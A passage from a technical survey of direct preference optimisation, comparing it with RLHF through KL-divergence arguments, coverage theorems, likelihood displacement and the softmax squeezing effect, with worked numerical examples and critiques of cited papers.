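The plot is good evidence that DPO fitted this target worse than EXO did, but weaker evidence about why. Both policies learned from preference pairs, so the plot concerns the K = 2 loss, not the loss in the theorem. Too much probability on unlikely responses also does not show which divergence a method minimises. In the three-response example, every fit, including the reverse-KL fit, gives too much probability to C, the target's least likely response, and DPO with equal counts overshoots by more than forward KL does. The plot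 also covers only continuations that the reference model produced in 256 attempts, so it cannot show any that the trained policies favour but the reference model almost never writes.

On the same film-review task, the paper also compares values of K for the generalised loss. With K = 4 and rewards from a learned model, the loss achieved a better trade-off between true reward and distance from the reference model than pairwise DPO. With K = 8, the trade-off became worse again. Ji and colleagues take the decline as a sign of mean-seeking, since a larger K brings the loss closer to forward KL. This is weak evidence, because going from pairs to K = 4 also brought the loss closer to forward KL, yet the trade-off improved. That step also changed the labels from one verdict per pair to reward scores, so the improvement may not be due to K alone.

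Later researchers have built on the claim, but they disagree about whether forward KL is a defect. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) applies it to image-generating diffusion models. It describes DPO as a forward-KL fit with mean-seeking behaviour, illustrates how forward and reverse KL differ with a two-dimensional toy problem, and proposes a reverse-KL loss instead. *ADPO* (2025) deliberately uses a forward KL over each candidate set. It argues that a mass-covering fit copes better with soft or noisy labels, while a reverse-KL fit that concentrates on one response is brittle when the labels are wrong. *ADPO*'s loss is a forward KL between two lists of probabilities, so the name is accurate. Whether the policy has the properties of a forward-KL fit over all possible responses depends on K, as it does for DPO.

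### Correcting the projection

If the trouble is that the true rewards lie off the surface that the policy can express, one remedy is to give the loss somewhere else to put the misfit. AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a trainable offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward. With no restriction, the offsets could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

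Σ π₀(y) δ(y) ∇log π₀(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, taken at the reference model. Adding such an offset to the true reward leaves the RLHF optimum where it was, to first order. In practice a penalty term enforces the condition approximately, one batch at a time for large models.

In the three-response example, the condition forces A and B to share the same offset. The offsets can then account for C's low reward, which the policy cannot represent, so only the gap between A and B determines φ. As long as the comparisons link all three responses, φ = 0.5/β regardless of the pair counts, and preference reversal no longer occurs.

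At β = 10 this gives 0.050, close to the reverse-KL value of 0.0526 that RLHF would reach. At β = 1 it gives 0.5, about half of RLHF's 0.995. The paper's guarantee is for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model and the first-order approximation is good. Developers often use values such as 0.1, where the approximation may not be good.

The experiments still favour AuxDPO. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% before training to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%. AuxDPO also did better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, the settings in which the policy should be least able to express the true rewards.

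That pattern fits the theory. But AuxDPO also did better when every parameter was trainable, and none of these tests measured how far the policies were from their target, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting misspecification.

### When the reference model favours the rejected response

A 2026 paper proposes a different condition for DPO and RLHF to agree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from a property of the target. For a preferred and a rejected response,

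log( p(preferred)/p(rejected) ) = log( π₀(preferred)/π₀(rejected) ) + (reward gap)/β.

If the reference model gives the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order, in which case the target itself makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The paper's main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if this never happens in the dataset. Otherwise, the paper argues, DPO can lower its loss by improving on the reference model while still ranking the rejected response first.

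They found this situation in 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair differed widely, with a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. Differences of that size are expected between whole responses because a longer response usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one. The reward term also depends on the scale of the scores. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02, and if that were a true Bradley–Terry reward, judges would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time.

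The measurement is a useful reminder that the target can rank responses differently from the judges, but the theorem does not establish a new condition for DPO's validity. DPO's derivation never requires the target to give preferred responses the higher probability, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that its central substitution works whether or not the target does. With a flexible policy and unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO still reaches the target when the reference model ranks the responses in the wrong order.

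The two halves of the proof use different losses. The first half, which shows that DPO and RLHF agree when the condition holds, averages the loss over judges' verdicts, so the loss is lowest at the true preference probability. The second half, which shows that they disagree when the condition fails, treats the preferred response as the winner every time. It relies on the fact that a policy can then always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses, which is also true when the condition holds. The disagreement therefore comes from the hard labels, regardless of how the reference model ranks the responses.

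Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the policy must separate the two responses by more. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to users' questions, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons after adjustment for length, and DPO won 25.1%. When the researchers first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the dataset, CPO won 27.6% and DPO 17.2%.

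A margin of this kind helps when the starting model is bad. But damaging the reference model also damages RLHF's target, and CPO changes the target by rewarding separation on the recorded pairs. The experiment doesn't include an RLHF policy trained from the same damaged model, so we can't tell how much of DPO's drop is a departure from RLHF and how much would also have occurred with RLHF.

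## What a finite set of preference pairs leaves undetermined

The exact results for DPO so far assume that each pair has many preference labels and that comparisons link every response. A real dataset usually has one label per pair and includes only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves away from the reference model, so β no longer determines where training ends. Because most responses never appear in the data, policies that behave very differently can have the same loss.

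### One verdict per pair

For a single pair, let the *margin* h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βh). If 80% of judges prefer the first response and the dataset records many of their verdicts, the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(βh) − 0.2 log σ(−βh),

which is lowest at βh = log 4, about 1.39. With one verdict, the second term is missing and the loss falls towards zero as h grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this 80% case to argue that the best policy on such data gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

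β still affects how far the policy has moved when the loss reaches a given level. A loss of 0.01 requires βh to be about 4.6. At β = 1, the policy gets there by raising the preferred response's probability about a hundredfold relative to the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, it takes a factor of about 10²⁰. As Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) put it in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, β can limit the speed of the drift but not its destination.

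This argument assumes that the model can satisfy every verdict at once. Statisticians call such data separable, and ordinary logistic regression has the same problem with them. Conflicting verdicts on prompts that the model treats alike would keep the margin finite. But a language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, so separability is a reasonable approximation. In practice developers stop training early, so the number of training steps partly determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which β is supposed to control.

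RLHF learns from the same preference pairs, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would also need infinite reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and its scores finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

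Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, (h − 1/(2β))², which also penalises the margin h for being too large. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and judges always prefer the first, DPO gives the first response all the probability at every β. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. A single verdict can still give IPO the wrong margin, but the error is limited. For the 80% pair, the margin would be 0.3/β with many verdicts and is ±0.5/β with one.

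Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three responses. When each pair was compared once and the verdicts fit a single ranking, DPO converged to the top response at every β, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. IPO's reward is a response's chance of beating a random response from the data, rather than the Bradley–Terry reward, so IPO has a different target and is not simply a better fit to DPO's tilted distribution.

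### Responses that never appear

Suppose that a dataset prefers response A to response B and never includes a third response, C. The reference model gives A and B equal probability. Here are two policies:

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so the margin is log 10 in each case and the losses are equal at any β. The first policy nearly always gives A, the preferred answer, while the second gives C nine times out of ten.

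IPO doesn't fix this, because its loss also depends only on the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) made this objection soon after IPO appeared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many minimisers when the data omit a response. Their proof that the minimiser is unique assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce.

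More comparisons of A and B would not help either. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 1. The first policy is then exactly the tilted distribution if C's reward is 3.8 below A's, and the second is if C's reward is 3.0 above A's. In both cases A's reward is 2.3 above B's, and comparisons of A and B can reveal only that difference. The data therefore do not determine the target distribution, whichever direction of KL divergence is used to fit it.

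The policies do differ in their distance from the reference model. KL(π || π₀) is 0.57 for the first and 1.19 for the second, mostly because of C. An RLHF run would sample C from the second policy and apply the KL penalty to it, whereas DPO evaluates its log-ratios only at A and B.

Fisch and colleagues analyze the case where the dataset omits some responses and each pair is labeled only once. They assume that no two pairs share a response and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response shrinks toward zero relative to that of its preferred partner, even if nearly all the probability goes to responses outside the dataset. In the example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.001, B one in a billion and C the rest has a lower loss than either policy in the table.

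### Likelihood displacement

A language model does not have a separate parameter for each response, so an update on A and B also changes the probability of C. Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

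Their simplest experiment used one-word answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
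|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row has the biggest fall but is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other rows, the two words in the pair have similar meanings, and words with the opposite meaning gain probability. Earlier explanations for the effect were limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, because the effect appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair, and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

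Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how models represent words. A model computes a hidden vector from the prompt and scores each word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning.

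As an invented example, suppose one coordinate stands for negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1, and their probabilities start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Training favours "No" over "Never" by lowering the hidden vector's negation coordinate by 2. This takes 2 off the score of "No" and 3 off "Never", and adds 2 to "Yes". "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are now 0.24, 0.01 and 0.75, so "Yes" has become the most likely response.

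For longer responses, the analysis leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on subsets of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as the warning sign, did not predict the fall in probability.

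They then used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and the researchers marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a general-purpose reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Breaking the ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results.

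Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping 15% also worked, but keeping more did not. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it improved refusals less. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO usually has such effects. Their theory describes the change at one instant of training and treats hidden vectors as free parameters. Many developers have used DPO successfully.

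### Later explanations and remedies

Later papers have looked for causes of displacement in both the pairs and the loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests that this interference can lower a preferred response's probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the unnormalised implicit reward, which does not account for the probability of unseen responses. These explanations are compatible. The loss allows displacement because it does not constrain the total probability of the responses in the data, and how the model generalises determines when displacement happens and which responses gain probability.

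Many proposed remedies add the missing constraint. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) shows that DPO's regulariser is a simplified version of one that covers all responses, and that the full version also determines the probabilities of unobserved responses. Summing over all responses is impossible, so the method approximates the sum. Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) constrains each response's own log-ratio rather than only the gap between two. Fisch and colleagues train the policy's implicit rewards to match the finite scores of a separate reward model. This removes the infinite margins, but the method still compares pairs, so their proof that it matches RLHF requires sufficiently diverse responses.

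Keeping the preferred response's probability high is not always the right goal, though. *C2-DPO* (2025) adds constraints that stop the probabilities of both responses in a pair from collapsing, and reports that the best models usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this should happen. Three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the model's features place the second midway between the others. The data compare only the first two, but a linear model that learns the gap between them correctly predicts a higher reward for the third. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the target gives the third response a probability of 0.989, so the probabilities of both responses in the data must fall. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make a response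 in the data the best one.)

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. Without the shared features, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of how good they were.

### The coverage theorem

Song and colleagues also ask how much data DPO needs for a guarantee. They call methods "offline" if they train only on recorded responses and "online" if they sample from the policy during training. Both kinds learn from the same recorded preferences. The analysis assumes that the recorded responses come from the reference model and that the learned reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) has a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from that model.

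The theorem compares two conditions on the data:

- *Global coverage*: there is a number C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model.
- *Local coverage*: the same bound, with its own constant, holds for every policy within a certain KL(π || π₀) of the reference model.

Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the regularised objective is at most of order C√ε, but without global coverage DPO has no guarantee. RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that its learned rewards are bounded and it finds the optimal policy for them. If the rewards lie between −R and R, that policy has a KL of at most 2R/β from the reference model, so the data needn't cover policies further away.

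The counterexample for DPO again has three responses, with a reference model that never produces C. The target therefore gives C zero probability too. The counterexample policy multiplies the target's probabilities for A and B by exp(−√ε/β) and gives the remaining probability to C. Its implicit reward is wrong by only √ε on A and B, which the assumption allows. At β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.905, so C gets 9.5% of the probability. The KL from the reference model is then infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. The DPO loss is the same as the target's, because A and B shrank by the same factor. RLHF can't produce this policy, because a reference probability of zero stays zero under any finite reward.

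For language models, the theorem explains what can go wrong better than it predicts what will. The counterexample shows that a bad policy satisfies the assumptions, but not that training would find it. Real language models give every response some probability, so C is finite, but it is too large for the guarantee to be useful. For example, a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 10% has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Song and colleagues point out that the local constant can be very large too, because a modest KL divergence still allows enormous ratios on individual responses.

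Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, which needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL from the reference model was 49, against 69 for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO, but that run also included a length penalty. Training took 18 hours, against 3 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on summarisation, so DPO's lack of this KL penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and online methods.

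### What "mass-covering" can mean for DPO

A forward-KL fit penalises a policy for giving little probability to responses that are likely under the target. The DPO loss on a finite dataset has no such penalty, as a second construction from Song and colleagues shows. Suppose all responses have the same reward, so the target is the reference model. The policy's implicit reward is correct except on one response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and an implicit reward that is 10 too high. The mean squared error is 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the error multiplies that response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the policy gives it almost all the probability, and the forward KL from the target is about 91. If that response is missing from the dataset, the DPO loss can still be at its minimum, even with unlimited preference labels for every recorded pair.

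Ji and colleagues' theorem avoids this only in the limit of many samples, where the ratios of policy to reference probability must average to 1. Over a fixed set of K responses, that average can be close to zero. Multiplying the policy's probabilities on all K responses by the same factor leaves the generalised loss unchanged, as it does for a pair. Drawing new candidates throughout training would eventually add the responses that the reference model produces reasonably often, whereas training on a fixed dataset can't add any that are missing.

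"Mass-covering" can still describe how DPO treats verdicts on recorded pairs. If judges choose B over A 20% of the time, and the data reflect this, a policy that makes B impossible relative to A has an infinite loss. With only one verdict per pair, the loss no longer prevents this, because it is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability relative to the chosen one. The loss on an ordinary preference dataset therefore can't make DPO mass-covering over whole responses. Whether the trained policy spreads its probability across many responses or concentrates it on a few depends on the starting model, how it generalises from the recorded pairs, and when the developers stop training.

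## The case that negative gradients and on-policy sampling seek modes

The argument that DPO is a forward-KL fit concerns the minimum of an idealised loss. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues study how policies move during training and reach the opposite conclusion. They call both DPO and reinforcement learning *mode-seeking* because both quickly move probability towards some of the high-reward responses. They attribute this to the *negative gradient*, which is the part of an update that lowers the probability of particular responses, and to *on-policy sampling*, which means training on responses drawn from the current policy rather than from a fixed dataset. They call methods that only imitate good responses *mode-covering*.

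The experiments are good evidence that negative gradients and on-policy sampling both speed up learning, mainly when the reference model rarely produces the best responses. The link to reverse KL is sound for reinforcement learning but much weaker for DPO. Lowering the probability of one response can raise the probability of responses that are already likely under the policy, and these may not be likely under the target.

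### Sorting the methods

The classification depends on whether a method samples from the current policy, whether it takes several gradient steps on the same samples, and whether it has a negative gradient.

| Method | What it does | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning, several steps per sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Reinforcement learning, one step per sample | Yes | No | Yes |
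| DPO, IPO | Compare a preferred and a rejected response | No | – | Yes |
| Pref-FT | Imitates preferred responses | No | – | No |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | Imitate recorded responses, weighted by reward or filtered to the best | No | – | No |
| Online RWR, online best-of-N | Do the same with fresh samples | Yes | Yes | No |

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights each response by exp(r/β) and then trains as in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has a negative gradient because developers usually subtract the average reward, so a below-average response gets a negative weight.

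In these experiments, a reward model trained on the recorded preferences scores the fresh samples from the on-policy methods. The methods use no new human judgements, so any advantage over DPO cannot come from extra labels.

### Experiments with rare and common rewards

The simplest experiments used a toy problem with a known reward, in which a response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reference policy rarely picks the highest-reward tokens in one version of the problem and often picks them in the other. For a fixed number of samples, drawing small batches from recent policies worked better than drawing large batches and training on stale responses. Stale responses hurt performance much more in the version where the reference policy rarely picks the best tokens.

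Offline, IPO earned more reward than best-of-N, which has no negative gradient. Adding a term to best-of-N that lowered the probability of bad responses closed the gap. IPO's advantage over RWR was smaller when the reference policy already favoured the best tokens.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models on three tasks in which the reward depends only on length. Min Length rewards short responses, which the reference model rarely writes. Mode Length rewards responses close to the dataset's average length of 203. Skew Length also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data are truncated, so the data cover the short lengths that the reference model seldom reaches. On Mode Length, all methods did about equally well. On the other two tasks, DPO beat both Pref-FT and offline RWR. The table gives the average length each method reached, where zero is best.

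| Method | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On-policy PPO | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 | 15.8 |

On Min Length, offline DPO matched on-policy DPO and beat PPO, so the negative gradient was enough without on-policy sampling. However, offline DPO took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.4 for on-policy DPO. The claim that negative gradients and on-policy sampling complement each other relies more on Skew Length, where the offline DPO result has a reported spread of 14.0.

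Larger experiments gave similar results. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, fresher samples improved both RWR and REINFORCE for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, DPO improved on the reference model far more than Pref-FT did. DPO lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses on AlpacaFarm, but raised those of preferred responses on UltraFeedback. The researchers suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability.

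PPO did about as well when it reused each sample for eight steps as when it took only one, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since the policy produced them. Best-of-N, which has no such safeguard, improved with two steps per sample but got worse with many.

These experiments all measure reward, not how much of the target each policy covers. Each length task also has only one best length, so these tasks can show that a method reaches a distant peak quickly, but not that it concentrates on one of several peaks and loses the others, which is what "mode-seeking" usually means.

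### What the lemmas prove

Lemma 6.1 in the paper concerns on-policy methods. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it correctly restates the reverse-KL result from the first section.

The lemma also covers on-policy weighted likelihood, such as online RWR, but its proof assumes that these methods have the same objective. Suppose that each round samples from the current policy, weights the responses by exp(r/β) and fits the result exactly. The first round gives the tilted distribution, but each later round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after T rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Tr/β). The policy therefore moves past the tilted distribution and keeps concentrating on the highest-reward responses. Such a method does seek modes, but not by minimising a reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

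Lemma 6.3 shows that maximising offline weighted log-likelihood is a forward-KL fit. If each response y has weight F(y), this objective fits the policy to the distribution proportional to π₀(y)F(y). That is the tilted distribution when F = exp(r/β), but a different one under other weights, such as those in best-of-N.

DPO falls under Lemma 6.2, which compares updates with and without a negative gradient. First, for at least one choice of rejected responses, the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows at least as much with the negative gradient as without it. This is because the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy, so the negative gradient cannot shrink the gap for every possible rejected response. Second, the preferred response's own probability also ends up higher with the negative gradient if the gradients of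 the two log-probabilities do not point in similar directions on average.

Neither part shows that DPO concentrates on one region of the target. A developer has to use the rejected responses in the dataset, which may not be the ones the lemma requires. The gap is also between only two responses, and a policy can widen it while giving most of its probability to a third. Tajwar and colleagues write that contrastive methods "do not optimize the reverse KL-divergence". They call DPO mode-seeking because it moves probability from rejected responses disproportionately to responses that are already likely under the current policy.

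They also compare the two divergences directly, for a policy with a separate logit for each response. (A *logit* is a score that a softmax turns into a probability by exponentiating and normalising.) If π is the policy, p the target and η the step size, one gradient step changes the logits by

η (p(y) − π(y)) under forward KL, and

η π(y) [ log( p(y)/π(y) ) + KL(π || p) ] under reverse KL.

Their Theorem 6.5 lists conditions under which the reverse-KL step moves probability more aggressively than the forward-KL step. When the policy currently gives two responses the same probability, the reverse-KL step separates them faster only if that probability is larger than the logarithmic mean of their target probabilities, an average that lies between the two. Reverse KL is therefore quick to separate responses that the policy produces too often.

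Reverse KL is slow to raise the probability of rare responses, because the factor π(y) multiplies the whole update. Suppose the target gives two responses 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.001 and 0.999. One step of forward KL changes the gap between their logits by 0.998η, while one step of reverse KL changes it by only 0.014η. Reverse KL would have to be faster in this case to explain the experiments, in which on-policy methods helped most when good responses were rare. More likely, the policy reaches the distant peak in stages. In the length tasks, slightly shorter responses earn slightly more reward, and fresh samples let training follow the policy as it moves.

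### Pushing down one word in a softmax

The effect of a negative gradient on the other options is easiest to see for a single word. Suppose that the next word is "cat" with probability 0.6, "dog" with probability 0.3 and "fox" with probability 0.1. The gradient of log π(fox) with respect to the three logits is

(0, 0, 1) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9).

To lower the probability of "fox", training moves the logits in the opposite direction. A step of size 1 adds 0.6 to the logit of "cat", adds 0.3 to that of "dog" and subtracts 0.9 from that of "fox". Exponentiating and normalising gives the second row of the table. The other rows use steps of the same size.

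| Update | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Push "fox" down | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| Push "cat" down | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 |
| Raise "dog" | 0.322 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| Raise "dog" and push "fox" down | 0.413 | 0.562 | 0.025 |

Pushing "fox" down also lowers the probability of "dog", even though the update doesn't target "dog". The probability of "cat" rises by 0.110, of which 0.074 comes from "fox" and 0.037 from "dog". This happens because the update raises the logit of every other word in proportion to the word's current probability, so the most likely word gains the most.

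Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, for a softmax classifier with fixed features, a negative gradient always lowers the probability of the class it targets and always raises the probability of the most likely other class. The effect is stronger when the targeted class is already unlikely. If "fox" starts at 0.001 and "dog" at 0.399, the same push still moves about 0.047 of probability from "dog" to "cat".

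They also simulated a classifier with 50 classes. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered the rest, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, its probability moved to those three. The first case resembles DPO on responses written by other models, and the second resembles DPO on the policy's own responses.

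### When the preferred response cancels the squeeze

When DPO pushes one response down, it always raises another. In the last row of the table, training raises "dog" and pushes "fox" down in the same context, so the terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel. The logit of "dog" rises by 1, the logit of "fox" falls by 1, and the logit of "cat" does not change. "Cat", the most likely word before the update, still loses probability because "dog" gains more than "fox" loses.

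The same two rows illustrate Lemma 6.2. Adding the push against "fox" makes "dog" 22 times as likely as "fox", instead of about 7 times when "dog" is raised alone. But it leaves "dog" with a lower probability, 0.562 instead of 0.590, and "cat" with a higher one. The lemma's first part holds here, but the condition for its second part fails.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that it matters less for whole responses. Once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, their later words have different contexts. Training then pushes probabilities up in one context and down in the other, and these effects cancel only to the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike. How much squeezing remains has to be measured experimentally.

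To measure it, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and then ran DPO. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, of paraphrases of each, and of unrelated text almost all fell. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely word at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning, as probability moved to the words that were already most likely.

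In a further experiment, the researchers kept the same preference pairs but fine-tuned the starting model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. This is fairly direct support for the mechanism, because training on bad answers makes little sense unless it matters how likely the rejected responses are when DPO begins.

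*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) connects the squeeze to falling probabilities for both responses in a pair and to repetitive output. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the squeeze in the same fixed-feature setting, treating a rejected response as a training example with a negative learning rate. Likelihood displacement, discussed in the previous section, has a related cause, but there, which responses gain probability depends on the similarity between them.

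The squeeze favours responses that are likely under the current policy, whether or not they are good, while a reverse-KL fit concentrates on responses that are likely under the target, which takes reward into account. With the squeeze, pushing "fox" down raises "cat" even if "cat" is a poor answer.

### How sampling changes the path

On-policy sampling limits how much training lowers the probability of very unlikely responses, because the policy seldom produces them. It also favors the response that is already most likely. Suppose "cat" and "dog" both have a reward of 1, "fox" has a reward of 0, and the policy starts with the reference model's probabilities. The target distribution then keeps "cat" and "dog" in their original ratio of 2 to 1.

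The average reward is 0.9. The exact policy gradient for each logit is the word's probability times the difference (reward minus average), which gives (0.06, 0.03, −0.09) for "cat", "dog" and "fox". This is one tenth of the push against "fox" in the table. The first step of on-policy DPO points in the same direction, because pairs of "cat" and "fox" occur twice as often as pairs of "dog" and "fox". If the dataset instead contains every pair equally often, the first DPO step changes the logits in the proportions (1, 1, −2), so the ratio of the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" stays at 2 to 1.

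In this example, the preference for the leader comes from the sampling, not the negative gradient, and it is temporary. Once "cat" gets too far ahead, comparisons with "dog" pull it back under DPO, and the KL penalty pulls it back in reinforcement learning. A policy that can represent the target will reach it if training goes on long enough.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how long that takes. They assume a separate parameter for each response, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, and they define the error as the difference between the true and implicit reward gaps. With uniform sampling of pairs, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. They also propose a sampler that mixes uniform pairs with pairs that the current policy separates widely, for which the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the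 bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the mixed sampler.

The mixed sampler works because it compensates for the shape of the logistic function σ. DPO corrects errors in the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another, but σ is nearly flat for large reward gaps, so a large error in the gap may hardly change that probability. The slope of σ at a gap z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). In the sampler's weighting of pairs, uniform pairs contribute the 2 in this denominator and widely separated pairs contribute the exponentials. The weighting roughly cancels the slope, which makes the update nearly proportional to the error in the reward gap.

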